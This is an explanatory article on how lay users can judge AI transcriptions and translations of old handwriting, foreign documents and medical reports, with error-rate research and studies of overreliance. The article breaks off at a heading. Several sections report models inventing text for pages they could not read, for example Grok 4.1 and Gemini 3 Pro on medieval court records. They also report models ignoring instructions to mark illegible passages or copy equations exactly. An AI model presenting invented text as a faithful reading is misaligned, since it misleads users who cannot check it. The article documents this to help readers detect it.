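# How lay users can check AI readings of texts they cannot read themselves

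## What it means to rely on a reading you cannot check

People now use AI models to transcribe old handwriting, translate foreign certificates and explain medical or legal language that they cannot read themselves. A reading is the model's account of what a text says, and many users cannot directly check whether it is accurate.

A German speaker might inherit a letter in Kurrent, the cursive hand that German schools taught until 1941. If she uploads a photo of it to a chatbot, she can have a page of grammatical German within a minute. The sentences connect and the names sound right, but to check the transcription she would have to compare it with the letter, which she cannot read.

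The genealogist James Tanner (2025) argues in *The Catch 22 of AI Handwriting Recognition* that nobody can verify an AI transcription of handwriting without being able to read the handwriting. Genealogists had by then come to accept such transcriptions, which Tanner attributes to how quickly the family-history company Ancestry indexed the 1950 US census. Volunteers at FamilySearch, another genealogy organisation, check the names in AI transcriptions. Tanner points out that correct names do not show that the rest of a document is correct, and in a will the rest includes who inherits.

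As one reader of the post pointed out, AI stops nobody from looking at the image, and people who read modern cursive have always struggled with the handwriting of earlier centuries. But until recently, someone who could not read a letter usually had either no transcription or one made by a person who could. Another reader asked several chatbots to transcribe a page of an 18th-century will. This reader could read about 90 percent of the words unaided, which was enough to see that the results were bad, and thought that at least two of the chatbots had drawn on other wills. Someone who could read none of the page would not have been able to see that the transcriptions were bad.

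Tanner's rule holds for full verification but not for partial tests. The woman with the letter can ask the model again and see whether the answer changes, or try it on a similar page that an archive has already transcribed. Each test catches some errors and misses others. Which tests she can use depends on what she can read and where the error arose.

### From marks to meaning

Getting from a written page to an understanding of the text can take up to four steps. Transcription copies the written signs into typed characters in the same language. Expansion writes out the abbreviations. Translation puts the result into another language, and explanation sets out what the text means or implies.

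Suppose the letter has the sentence *Wir haben das Rind im März verloren*, "We lost the cow in March". A capital R and a capital K can look much alike in Kurrent. If the model misreads the R as a K, the transcription has *Kind*, "child", and the German is still grammatical. The translation, "We lost the child in March", is then a correct translation of the misread sentence. An explanation might add that many children died young in those years, which is true and makes the mistake more convincing. A descendant may then wrongly add a dead child to the family tree.

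A model can also make errors when it expands abbreviations. The German *d. J.* can stand for *dieses Jahres* ("of this year") or *der Jüngere* ("the younger"), so a model can copy the letters correctly but choose the wrong expansion, losing the phrase that distinguishes a son from his father. Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Archives*, found that historians have no shared standard for modernising spelling, writing out abbreviations or supplying missing letters. A user who receives smooth modern text may therefore be reading the model's edits as well as its transcription.

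Bui, Arafat and colleagues (2026), in *When Simpler Is Better*, traced errors through these steps in medieval Latin. They assembled 1,383 manuscript lines, each with a correct transcription and a published English translation, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translate them. In one line, two sides lay down their arms and pause. Given only the image, GPT-4o produced "And he, as a powerful protector of peace, subdued the arms." When the researchers added a rough transcription from software built for medieval documents, it produced "And with the arms laid aside, each side paused," which is close to the published version. Both sentences are fluent English, and a person without Latin has no grounds for preferring either. A model that goes straight from image to English also leaves no transcription to inspect.

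A correct transcription does not guarantee a correct translation. The software with the fewest wrong characters led to worse translations than a rival that expanded abbreviations, because the expanded words helped GPT-4o most. Translations from perfect transcriptions scored only about 2 points higher than those from the best automatic ones, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the published translations. Bui and colleagues attribute the small gain to the translation step itself and to the looseness of the published translations. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

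### Three kinds of user

The woman with the Kurrent letter knows German but can't read the old handwriting, so she can notice a word that nobody used in 1890 or a relative who never existed. She can also use the transcription to learn some letter shapes, then find a word on the page and check whether the strokes could spell it. If the transcription makes sense to her, that is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the model produces sensible German whether or not it has read the page correctly.

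A man with his great-grandfather's Ottoman Turkish deed may know neither the script nor the language. He cannot judge the transcription, and he can tell whether the English translation reads well but not whether it is accurate. Most of his checks must come from outside the text. He can compare different models' answers, test the dates against what he knows of the family, or pay someone to read a few lines. He can also learn the ten digit shapes in an hour, which helps him check the years and sums. An English speaker with a typed Polish birth certificate is slightly better off because she can check the transcription letter by letter, though not the translation.

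A patient can read every word of a pathology report in her own language and still not know what it means. Since she doesn't need the AI to transcribe or translate the report, any mistake it makes will be in the explanation. For example, it might treat "unremarkable" as worryingly vague when the pathologist meant that the tissue looked normal. She can confirm that the report contains the words the explanation relies on, but rereading it will not tell her what a pathologist means by them.

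The same person can be in all of these positions in one week with different documents, and a check that works for the letter may be useless for the pathology report.

### How researchers count errors

Researchers score a transcription against a ground truth, a version that competent people have made or confirmed. They count the smallest number of changes that would turn the AI text into the ground truth: characters to substitute (S), characters missing from the AI text (D, for deletions) and characters that the AI added (I, for insertions). Dividing by the number of characters in the ground truth (N) gives the character error rate:

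CER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate uses the same formula with words in place of characters. It is usually higher than the character error rate because one wrong character makes a whole word wrong. Both rates can exceed 100 percent if a model adds enough text.

Suppose an account book has the entry "Paid to Anna Maurer 150 florins", which is six words and 31 characters, counting spaces. Three faulty transcriptions score as follows.

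| AI transcription | Changes needed | Character error rate | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to Anna Maurer 750 florins | 1 | 3.2% | 16.7% | The sum is five times too large |
| Paid to Anna Mauser 150 florins | 1 | 3.2% | 16.7% | The money goes to a different person |
| Payd to Anna Maurer 150 florin | 2 | 6.5% | 33.3% | None of substance |

The harmless version has the worst score and is the only one that looks wrong to someone who cannot read the original. If the false sum were the only mistake on a page of 2,000 characters, the character error rate would be 0.05 percent, and the page would count as almost perfect.

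The same kind of error occurs with real documents. *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), an essay by an editor of the letters of the US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on that correspondence. The model read nearly every word of some very bad handwriting, but in one letter it turned "Vetos" into "Votes", which drastically changed a sentence about presidents rejecting bills from Congress. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports altered names of people and countries in transcriptions of Uruguayan archive pages, which hardly affected the error rates. A low rate means that most characters are right, but the wrong ones may be in the name, date or amount, which are often all the user cares about.

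### Two kinds of software

A traditional handwriting recogniser works from shapes. It straightens and cleans the image, cuts it into lines and matches the patterns of ink to characters it has learned from labelled examples. It does well on hands like those in its examples and much worse on others. According to Humphries and colleagues, teaching it a new hand takes 75 or more correctly transcribed pages, far more than most families have. Some recognisers also use a little knowledge of language, but they still rely mostly on shapes.

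A vision-language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, joins an image processor to a large language model. The image processor turns the page into numbers, and the language model uses them to generate the transcription one piece at a time. Each piece depends on the image, but also on the text generated so far and what usually follows such text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "language prior" for the model's expectation, formed in training, of which words are likely, whatever the page contains.

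A vision-language model reads partly by predicting likely words from their context. This helps where ink is faded or blotted, because the surrounding words often show what is missing, but it can also lead the model to print a likely word that is not on the page. A traditional recogniser that confuses e with c may print "lcttcr", which anyone can see is wrong. A vision-language model that has trouble with the same letters tends to print a real word, so the error is harder to notice.

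Gardella and colleagues tested newer vision-language models and traditional text recognisers on 175 mostly typewritten pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship, scanned from poor microfilm. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median word error rate of 5 percent, compared with 22 percent for the best traditional recogniser. Users of vision-language models therefore get far fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to notice.

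### How accurate current models are

AI models have quickly become better at reading English handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries. In 2024, the best general models got roughly 9 to 16 percent of words wrong in tests by Humphries and colleagues. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro got about 1.3 percent wrong, not counting errors in capitals and punctuation, according to Mark Humphries in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*. Models read few other kinds of document nearly as accurately.

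*CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison by language. The Stanford team gathered historical pages from 155 collections and tested models on 29 languages, with 30 test pages for each language in print, in handwriting or in both. They also trained their own small model, also named CHURRO, on other pages from the same collections. They score each reading from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the correct text. To get the score, they divide the number of changes needed to correct the reading by the length of the longer text, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 100. A score of 80 means that roughly one character in five is wrong, missing, added or out of place.

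| Language | Print, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Print, CHURRO | Handwriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Handwriting, CHURRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| French | 93.5 | 89.6 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| German | 76.9 | 82.3 | 73.9 | 83.1 |
| Latin | 87.5 | 92.0 | 66.5 | 70.9 |
| Sanskrit | 89.7 | 93.1 | 15.8 | 21.5 |
| Japanese | 61.7 | 74.1 | 18.0 | 59.6 |
| Chinese | 6.6 | 6.2 | 74.6 | 78.2 |
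| Italian | – | – | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Arabic | – | – | 87.0 | 77.5 |
| Turkish | – | – | 45.7 | 69.1 |
| Hebrew | – | – | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Khmer | – | – | 24.6 | 25.7 |
| Average, all languages tested | 80.9 | 82.3 | 63.6 | 70.1 |

A language's unfamiliarity to English speakers is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on Arabic handwriting than on English. The language alone doesn't explain the scores either. Sanskrit scored nearly 90 in print but 16 in handwriting, while Chinese did far worse in print, where many of the pages were two-page newspaper spreads with vertical text and irregular article borders. A model that reads such columns in the wrong order scores badly even if it recognises many of the characters.

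*METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, along with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and others, on 453 images in the same 29 languages. Most of the images came from the Stanford collection. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with average character error rates of 17.6 percent on print and 28.5 percent on handwriting. Its rate ranged from 1.1 percent for Czech to 73 percent for Chinese, with Hindi at 7.8 percent and Khmer at 67 percent. Google and Anthropic have released newer models since, so current error rates will be lower. The figures for many languages are also rough, because each is based on only about ten pages.

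In English, Gemini 3 Pro got 17.3 percent of characters wrong in this test, compared with roughly one word in 75 in Humphries's. The documents account for much of the gap. One English page in the newer test has more than 20,000 characters of handwriting. Humphries also chose the model's settings carefully, while Boillet and colleagues left most of them at their defaults. Results for German vary widely even within a single test. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 5.7 percent on paragraphs from 19th-century newspapers and 56.3 percent on handwritten administrative records from 1470 to 1805. The owner of a Kurrent letter can therefore learn very little from an average error rate for German.

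Models can fail completely on specialised handwriting. In December 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several leading models on medieval English court records (*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to attempt a transcription, so a user would at least know that it had not read the text. Grok 4.1 invented a transcription. Gemini 3 Pro produced acceptable transcriptions of three cases, with fewer than 30 percent of words wrong, but in nine cases it generated text that appears nowhere in the manuscript.

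Results also vary from page to page within one collection. On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.7 percent and a mean of 11.2 percent. Most pages were nearly free of errors, but a few were transcribed so badly that they raised the mean. Someone with a single letter cannot tell from either figure whether her transcription is one of the bad ones.

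## How AI readings go wrong while still sounding right

A vision-language model generates a transcription one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the image and the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, usually the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The ink and the language prior both affect these probabilities, so the finished transcription doesn't show which words came mainly from the page.

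The sentence about the lost cow shows how the two combine. Suppose that after *Wir haben das*, German writers use *Kind* ("child") 20 times as often as *Rind* ("cow"). A reader who weighed the evidence perfectly would multiply those odds by how well the strokes fit *K* relative to *R*. The table shows the results for three states of the ink, using invented figures.

| State of the ink | Fit of the strokes, R to K | Probability of *Rind* | Probability of *Kind* |
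|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99 to 1 | 83% | 17% |
| Blurred | 60 to 40 | 7% | 93% |
| Faded away | 50 to 50 | 5% | 95% |

When ink is blurred, the strokes may still favour the right letter, but not by enough to outweigh the model's expectation of which words are likely. Where the ink is gone, the reading depends on that expectation alone. The model can misread old spellings for the same reason. "Imploy" is rare in modern English and differs from "employ" by one letter, so the model is likely to read it as "employ" unless the ink is very clear. The model also predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so later words may fit an earlier mistake better than they fit the page.

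Real models do not carry out this multiplication as a separate step. They also make mistakes on clearly legible text, which the multiplication would not predict.

### Errors on clear text

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model made for reading documents, on a printed sentence in which several words had been replaced with absurd ones. The model read the clearly printed "Squeaker" as "Square". It also read "rebound" as "rebroadcast", which suited a sentence about publishing.

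Lee and colleagues built a larger test, FaithC4, on the same principle. They took 1,455 single-page texts from the web in English, Chinese and Korean and made versions with about 5 percent of the characters changed. One version had scrambled words ("sdanartd" for "standard"), another had similar-looking letters ("stsndord") and a third had random ones ("xkpmewqi"). Every page was clean and legible, and a faithful transcription would reproduce the nonsense. They ran 15 systems on these pages. The table gives some of the results for scrambled English words.

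| System | Type | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Error rate on a clean page | Error rate on untouched words of an altered page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General model | 0.60% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General model | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General model | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
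| InternVL3.5-4B | General model | 10.40% | 46.37% | 1.34% | 7.89% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Document model | 4.81% | 58.63% | 0.42% | 3.76% |
| Tesseract | Traditional recogniser | 0.69% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |

The 58.63 percent figure for olmOCR is a share of its errors, not of all the scrambled words. It got about 5 in 100 scrambled words wrong, including fewer than 3 in 100 where it restored the original word. Even the worst systems transcribed most scrambled words as printed.

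The last two columns may matter more to someone with an old letter. On pages with scrambled words, models also made more mistakes in the unscrambled words. Qwen3-VL-4B, which is not in the table, had an error rate on unscrambled words 7.3 times its rate on clean pages. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B were equally accurate on clean pages, but Qwen3.5-4B became far less reliable when a few words were scrambled. A model's score on modern print is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a page full of odd spellings.

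Lee and colleagues then examined the internal calculations of Qwen3-VL-4B. They highlighted one word on each page, asked the model for that word alone, and compared its calculations for the altered and original versions. The model restored 20 of about 400 scrambled words to their original spelling. Nineteen of these were among the quarter of words whose internal representations differed least from those of the originals. At most of the stages they checked, the model's attention to a word was higher when the word was scrambled, so the errors do not seem to come from skipping over it. The model restored 8 to 10 percent of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. It never restored a word made of random letters. An old spelling that differs from the modern one by a single letter may be at more risk than these scrambled words, though they did not test old spellings.

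Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, found similar behaviour in arithmetic. They used recorded pen strokes to build handwritten equations with one wrong digit, such as 37 × 9 = 533, and asked models to transcribe them. Some transcriptions had the correct answer, 333, instead. Models sometimes confuse digits by chance, so they estimated how often this would produce the correct equation. Across 10 openly available models, they expected a total of about 42 such cases and counted 431.

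Of the 431 changes, 218 were to digits that the same model had read correctly all three times when the page had no operator or equals sign. If the models weighed evidence as in the table about *Rind* and *Kind*, they would mostly change doubtful digits. In another test, the models had to give one digit and then the whole equation in a single reply. For one set of images, one model named the right digit but put a different one in the equation in 13.7 percent of its replies. When the equations came as typed text instead of images, the models almost never changed them. The arithmetic seems to override the digit while the model is writing out what it sees.

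The newest models in the test did this less often. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 1.2 percent of the false equations, GPT-6.1 Sol 1.1 percent and GPT-6 Luna 3.4 percent. Sol's ten corrections are too few to rule out ordinary confusion between digits. These errors are hard to notice because the corrected equation adds up.

### Why one explanation does not fit every model

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that produce fluent wrong words are ignoring the page. They compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers for each language, using 90 pages of Ancient Greek and 140 of Arabic from printed books. They also made clean pages with altered text. Shuffling whole words hardly changed accuracy, but mixing up the letters as much as possible raised the models' character error rates by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek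 and 11 to 26 in Arabic. The recognisers' rates rose by no more than 6 points.

The language prior could explain this gap, but so could simple difficulty with unfamiliar strings of letters. To separate the two, the researchers measured how much the image contributed to each token in the models' transcriptions of the real Greek pages. They ran the same model with and without the image and compared the probabilities:

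image gain = log P(token, given image and prompt) − log P(token, given prompt only)

A high image gain means the image made the token much more likely. A value near zero means the model would have been about as likely to produce the token without the image. If the language prior causes fluent wrong words, those words should have a lower image gain than small misreadings such as a wrong accent.

In olmOCR, wrong words depended less on the image than wrong accents did, by 0.31. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they depended more on the image, by 0.68. A third model, Qwen3-VL-2B, showed no clear difference. In Arabic, wrong words had the lower typical gain in all three models. A fluent wrong word can therefore be either a misreading of the ink or a guess from context, and a reader can't tell which from its fluency.

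The difference matters for fixing the errors. M3ID, a method that boosts image-dependent tokens, lowered the two Qwen models' character error rates by 1 to 2 points in Greek but raised them by 3 to 8 points in Arabic.

### Loops and missing text

Some failures are obvious without any knowledge of the language. A model can loop, repeating the same word or symbol until it reaches its length limit. Gardella and colleagues saw this on the Uruguayan pages, often where the document had a long row of dots, and models have also looped on Hebrew manuscripts. In the Greek and Arabic study, each vision-language model looped on at most 1.5 percent of pages or lines, and the traditional recognisers never did. However, one model's 49 looping Arabic lines had an average character error rate of 6,894 percent.

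Loops and missing passages help explain why Qwen 3.6's mean error rate on the Uruguayan pages was so far above its median. The traditional recogniser docTR made more mistakes on a typical page but failed badly on fewer pages. Its median character error rate, 5.7 percent, was more than three times Qwen's, while its mean, 10.2 percent, was slightly lower.

A user can often spot a large omission by comparing the shape of the transcription with the page. If the letter has five paragraphs and the transcription has three, something is missing. Gardella and colleagues found gaps at the beginning, middle and end of documents. Smaller gaps don't show up this way, especially if the model has not kept the line breaks. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a line from an 18th-century book that begins "Vespasian, i. 6. and succeeded by Julius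 Frontinus". The model left out the emperor's name and the reference and started at "and succeeded by".

*Can Multi-Modal LLMs Transcribe Historic Documents?* (Brumfield, 2024) gives an early example of how much a small omission can matter. Brumfield tested GPT-4o on a draft from Virginia's revolutionary conventions, full of crossings-out and insertions, in which the colonists accuse their governor, Lord Dunmore, of threatening to "Emancipate our Slaves". Transkribus, a program for transcribing historical documents, produced garbled text that included "Emaneepate oellaves". GPT-4o produced a sensible passage that didn't mention slaves or emancipation. It also changed "destroy" to "devour" and included crossed-out words as if they were part of the text.

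Neither transcription had the words a historian of slavery would search for, and both missed Dunmore's name, which was very faint. But the garbled one would have made a careful reader look at the page again. Although a newer model might well read the phrase, GPT-4o's transcription is still a good example of an error that no one could notice without seeing the original.

### Text in the wrong script

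When a script was rare in a model's training data, the model often transcribes it into a different script. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on short printed texts in 158 scripts. On the Latin alphabet, the best system, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, transcribed 95.3 percent of sentences with at most 5 percent of characters wrong. On the 148 least common scripts, no system reached this accuracy for more than 7.7 percent of sentences.

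Averaged over all scripts and systems, 68.4 percent of outputs were in the wrong script, 13.1 percent were junk such as repeated digits or punctuation, and only 6.0 percent were empty. Some systems turned Gujarati into Devanagari (the script of Hindi) and Thaana (the script of the Maldives) into Arabic. One document model, dots.ocr, returned nothing 42.1 percent of the time, so users could at least see that it had failed.

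Someone who can't read either script may still notice the change by comparing shapes, because Devanagari letters usually hang from a horizontal bar and Gujarati letters do not. Latin letters in the middle of an Arabic line are easier to see, and all five vision-language models in the Greek and Arabic study sometimes produced them.

An AI can answer in the right script and still get the text wrong. GPT-4.1 always answered in Khmer script when shown Khmer and in Ethiopic script when shown Ethiopic, but it got more than 5 percent of the characters wrong in every sentence in both scripts. Kargaran and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 the language, the script and every character in the image. This made no difference for 125 of 149 scripts, so a user is unlikely to fix the problem by naming the script.

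The benchmark gives each script equal weight, and many are ancient or very rare, so the average is a poor measure of performance on common languages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 are also weaker than today's best models.

### Modernised spelling

Models often replace old or mistaken spellings with standard ones. In the 18th-century books that Vesalainen and colleagues studied, a version of Qwen turned "Antient history" into "Ancient history" and "imploy their thoughts" into "employ their thoughts". These changes may not bother someone who only wants to know what a letter says, but they matter more to a genealogist tracing a surname through its spellings, or to a court that needs the exact wording of a document.

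The corrections are also inconsistent. On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen 3.6 corrected *avejas*, a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but kept *permamentes*, a misspelling of "permanent". A user who finds one odd spelling in a transcription cannot assume that the model has preserved the others. Someone who knows the language may become suspicious if a letter from 1750 has fully modern spelling, but a user who doesn't will probably not notice.

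Asking the model not to correct anything helps somewhat. When Lee and colleagues added such an instruction, two Qwen models made about 30 to 50 percent fewer of the extra errors caused by altered words, but slightly more mistakes on clean pages. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama told their 10 open models to copy each equation exactly, even if it was wrong. All changed fewer digits, but six still corrected equations at least twice as often as chance would explain.

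Abbreviations give the model more possible readings to choose from, and a wrong expansion can look normal. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites a case in which a system expanded the Latin abbreviation *dia* to *diaconus*, "deacon", instead of *diabolus*, "devil".

### Invented text

Gardella and colleagues call an error a hallucination if the text is plausible but the image either contradicts it or gives no direct evidence for it. By this definition, adding a plausible word where the page has none is a hallucination, but misreading a blurred e as a c is not.

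Invented text is common in heavily damaged areas. In one study, researchers prompted the models not to invent missing text and to write *[ilegible]* where they could not read the page. In one example, most of the models still produced plausible words for a patch with no readable words. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from patterns the models had learned from other text. The absence of an *[ilegible]* mark therefore does not show that the page was readable.

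Some models added people to lists of names even though the rest of the list was clear, so faded ink isn't the only cause of such errors. The same work on medieval manuscripts cites research on digitised birth certificates, in which models trained to transcribe and standardise middle names gave them to people who had none. A descendant could easily mistake an added name for a forgotten relative, because a list of names has no story or grammar for the extra name to disrupt.

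A test at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln (UNL) in late 2025 shows how convincing whole invented sentences can be. UNL's *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription* describes a 1941 form from a project that planted trees on the American prairies. A staff member gave it to three chatbots with the instruction "Transcribe this". These are the results for two of the handwritten entries:

| Chatbot | Name (probably Percy Trieglaff) | Remarks on the planting |
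|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Percy Brieglaff | "Ground preparation good, rows running straight and tamping good." |
| Copilot | Conservation Camp Forestry | "Good soil and everything good. Trees were very satisfactory." |
| Claude | Charles Darby Jeffry | Planting "in a very satisfactory manner", with all trees "set in auger holes" |

Gemini's remarks appear to be correct. All three versions would suit a planting report, and Claude's is the most detailed, with an extra sentence about how the crew worked. Someone who saw only that version might trust it because it is so specific. The staff member thought Gemini might even be right about "Brieglaff", since the handwriting was hard to read.

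Copilot made a more noticeable mistake at the top of the form, where it gave the location as Norfolk County, Virginia. A user who knew that the project worked on the prairies could reject the location without reading the handwriting. Invented text is easiest to notice when it conflicts with something the user already knows.

### Swapped names and words

A model can also replace a legible name or word with a different one. Gardella and colleagues found that the replacement was often of the same kind, such as another person's name or another country. The sentence still works, so a reader can't spot the error from its grammar.

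Ordinary words can change in the same way. In the 18th-century books, Qwen turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced", which almost reverses the point. It also turned "Groans of the Britains", the traditional name for a fifth-century plea from the Britons to Rome, into "Gentleman of the Britains". Most readers would not recognise the lost phrase, though a historian might.

The share of mistakes that are real words varies with the material and the system. In the Arabic books, 44.5 percent of the vision-language models' misread words were real words, compared with 21.9 percent for Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar books. Vesalainen and colleagues found no clear gap of this kind between Qwen and TrOCR, a smaller model made for text recognition. Both often produced real words by mistake, so a spellchecker would miss many of their errors.

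Someone who knows the language may notice a name that doesn't fit the family, but a person who knows neither the language nor the handwriting has almost no chance of noticing a swapped name unless the right one also appears in another document. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so we can't tell from their study how often to expect one. They tested only models that run on local computers, because the archive is sensitive.

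### When language knowledge helps

The same use of context often gives the right answer where letter shapes alone would not. Vesalainen and colleagues trained Qwen and TrOCR on the same lines of 18th-century print and tested them on about 10,000 other lines. Qwen got 0.60 percent of characters wrong and TrOCR got 1.05 percent wrong. The gap was wider on black-and-white scans, which lose much of the detail, with error rates of 0.77 percent for Qwen and 1.46 percent for TrOCR. Qwen is a far larger model, so its use of context may not account for the whole difference. Still, someone who chose TrOCR to avoid modernised spellings would get more errors overall.

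Kawakatsu and Ishiyama removed the context by cutting each equation into separate symbols and having the models read them one at a time. Six of the 10 models then no longer corrected false equations more often than the test allowed. But the share of true equations they transcribed perfectly fell by at least 24 percentage points, because many handwritten digits are hard to identify alone.

Sometimes a model corrects a misprint in the source instead of copying it. In *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025), Claude transcribed old Estonian-German dictionaries and changed the misprint *höble-keed* to *höbbe-keed*, "silver chain". The correction would help a reader looking up the word, but not an editor who needed an exact copy.

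Some leading models now rewrite very little clear text. Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled English words in FaithC4, and its word error rate rose by at most 0.23 percentage points on any kind of altered English page, about as little as the traditional recognisers' rates did. Humphries found no invented passages in 10,000 words of transcription. These results come from easier material than many users have. In Korean, Gemini-3-Flash's word error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points on altered pages. The larger Gemini 3 Pro invented text for nine of the medieval court cases described earlier, so a model that copies clear English faithfully may still invent text when it cannot read the handwriting.

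## Why people accept readings they cannot judge

Someone who receives an AI reading can accept or reject it, and the reading can be right or wrong. Researchers name these four combinations as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues did in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022).

| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
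| The reading is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Someone who accepts 8 of 10 wrong readings has a rate of 80 percent, no matter how many correct ones they accept.

Suppose a family historian receives 100 short transcriptions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. At first she is wary, but after some months she trusts the model more. With invented figures, her decisions might change like this:

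| | Right ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Good decisions | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 25% |
| Trusting | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 75 | 75% |

She now accepts 85 transcriptions instead of 65, but she makes the right decision no more often, because she accepts ten more right ones and ten more wrong ones. She may well be worse off, since rejecting a right transcription wastes some of her time, while accepting a wrong one can put an unrelated person in the family tree.

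Most experiments on reliance use questions with a fixed set of answers. When there are only two answers, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a person who overrides wrong advice automatically gets the right one. Someone who rejects a wrong transcription of a letter still doesn't know what the letter says, so they have less to gain from being suspicious.

### Faulty translations in a museum

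Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied how ordinary people use faulty translations. They recruited visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and analysed answers from 452 people. Of these, 63 said they knew no Spanish, 353 said they knew some and 36 said they knew it well.

The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a Spanish sentence about a place she had been, with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

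The translations in the first and last rounds were correct. Those in the two middle rounds contained errors. Each visitor saw only fluency errors, which spoil the English, or only adequacy errors, which change the meaning.

| Kind of error | Translation shown | What the Spanish means | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol" | The speakers hung from the tree | None intended |
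| Adequacy, harmless | "Take it to the third floor" | I went up to the third floor | None intended |
| Adequacy, misleading | "There were several girls in glasses" | There were several small screens | Points to the wrong picture |

The girls in glasses also appeared in the harmless group, with different pictures. The right picture there showed screens with women in glasses on them, so the same mistranslation led to the right answer.

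Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error, and their choices were about equally accurate whichever kind they saw. Those who knew some Spanish noticed the broken English but not the changed meanings. Those who knew no Spanish did not reliably notice any of the errors, including the broken English, which English speakers had spotted when the researchers were preparing the material.

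Misleading translation errors led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often. As a main effect in the statistical model, these errors reduced the odds of a correct choice to about a ninth of what they were with a correct translation.

Visitors with less Spanish were also less confident in their choices, so they were not following the translations out of strong belief in them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied too much on the translations because they had no strategy for evaluating them and no other information to use. Visitors who saw misleading errors were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who knew too little Spanish to make the comparison.

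Visitors relied on the translation partly because of the study's design. Everyone had to choose a picture, and visitors without Spanish had almost no other clue, whereas someone with a letter they cannot read can leave a question open or ask someone else. The 63 visitors without Spanish were also split across three kinds of error, or about 21 people for each, so their failure to notice broken English may partly reflect the small numbers. The result for people with some Spanish comes from a much larger group, and it suggests that a little knowledge of a language is enough to notice clumsy English but often not enough to notice a wrong meaning.

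At the end, visitors rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to use the translator again. The average was 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning. These differences are small, but they suggest that people become warier when a translation reads badly or misleads them. The visitors knew that a translation had misled them only because the researchers told them which picture was right.

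### Why fluent text is weak evidence

Readers who cannot check a translation's accuracy may infer it from the translation's fluency. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) cites evidence that fluency errors lower trust more than adequacy errors (errors in meaning) do, even though adequacy errors can be more misleading.

This shortcut works well if mistakes usually make the prose worse, as they often did with older software. Suppose two systems each get 80 percent of readings right (again an invented figure), but their mistakes look different.

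| System | Right readings that sound fluent | Wrong readings that sound fluent | Chance that a fluent reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| Language model | 99% | 95% | 81% |

Fluency raises the chance that a reading is right from 80 to 95 percent with the older software, but by only about one percentage point with the language model, because nearly all of the model's wrong readings are fluent too. Someone who learned to trust fluent text by using older software or human translators will trust the language model too much.

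In its guidance *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?*, updated in July 2026, the Library of Congress says that volunteers should not submit an AI transcription of a text they lack the skills to transcribe themselves.

Fluency may also make people defer to AI more than they would to a plainer system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

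### The cost of checking

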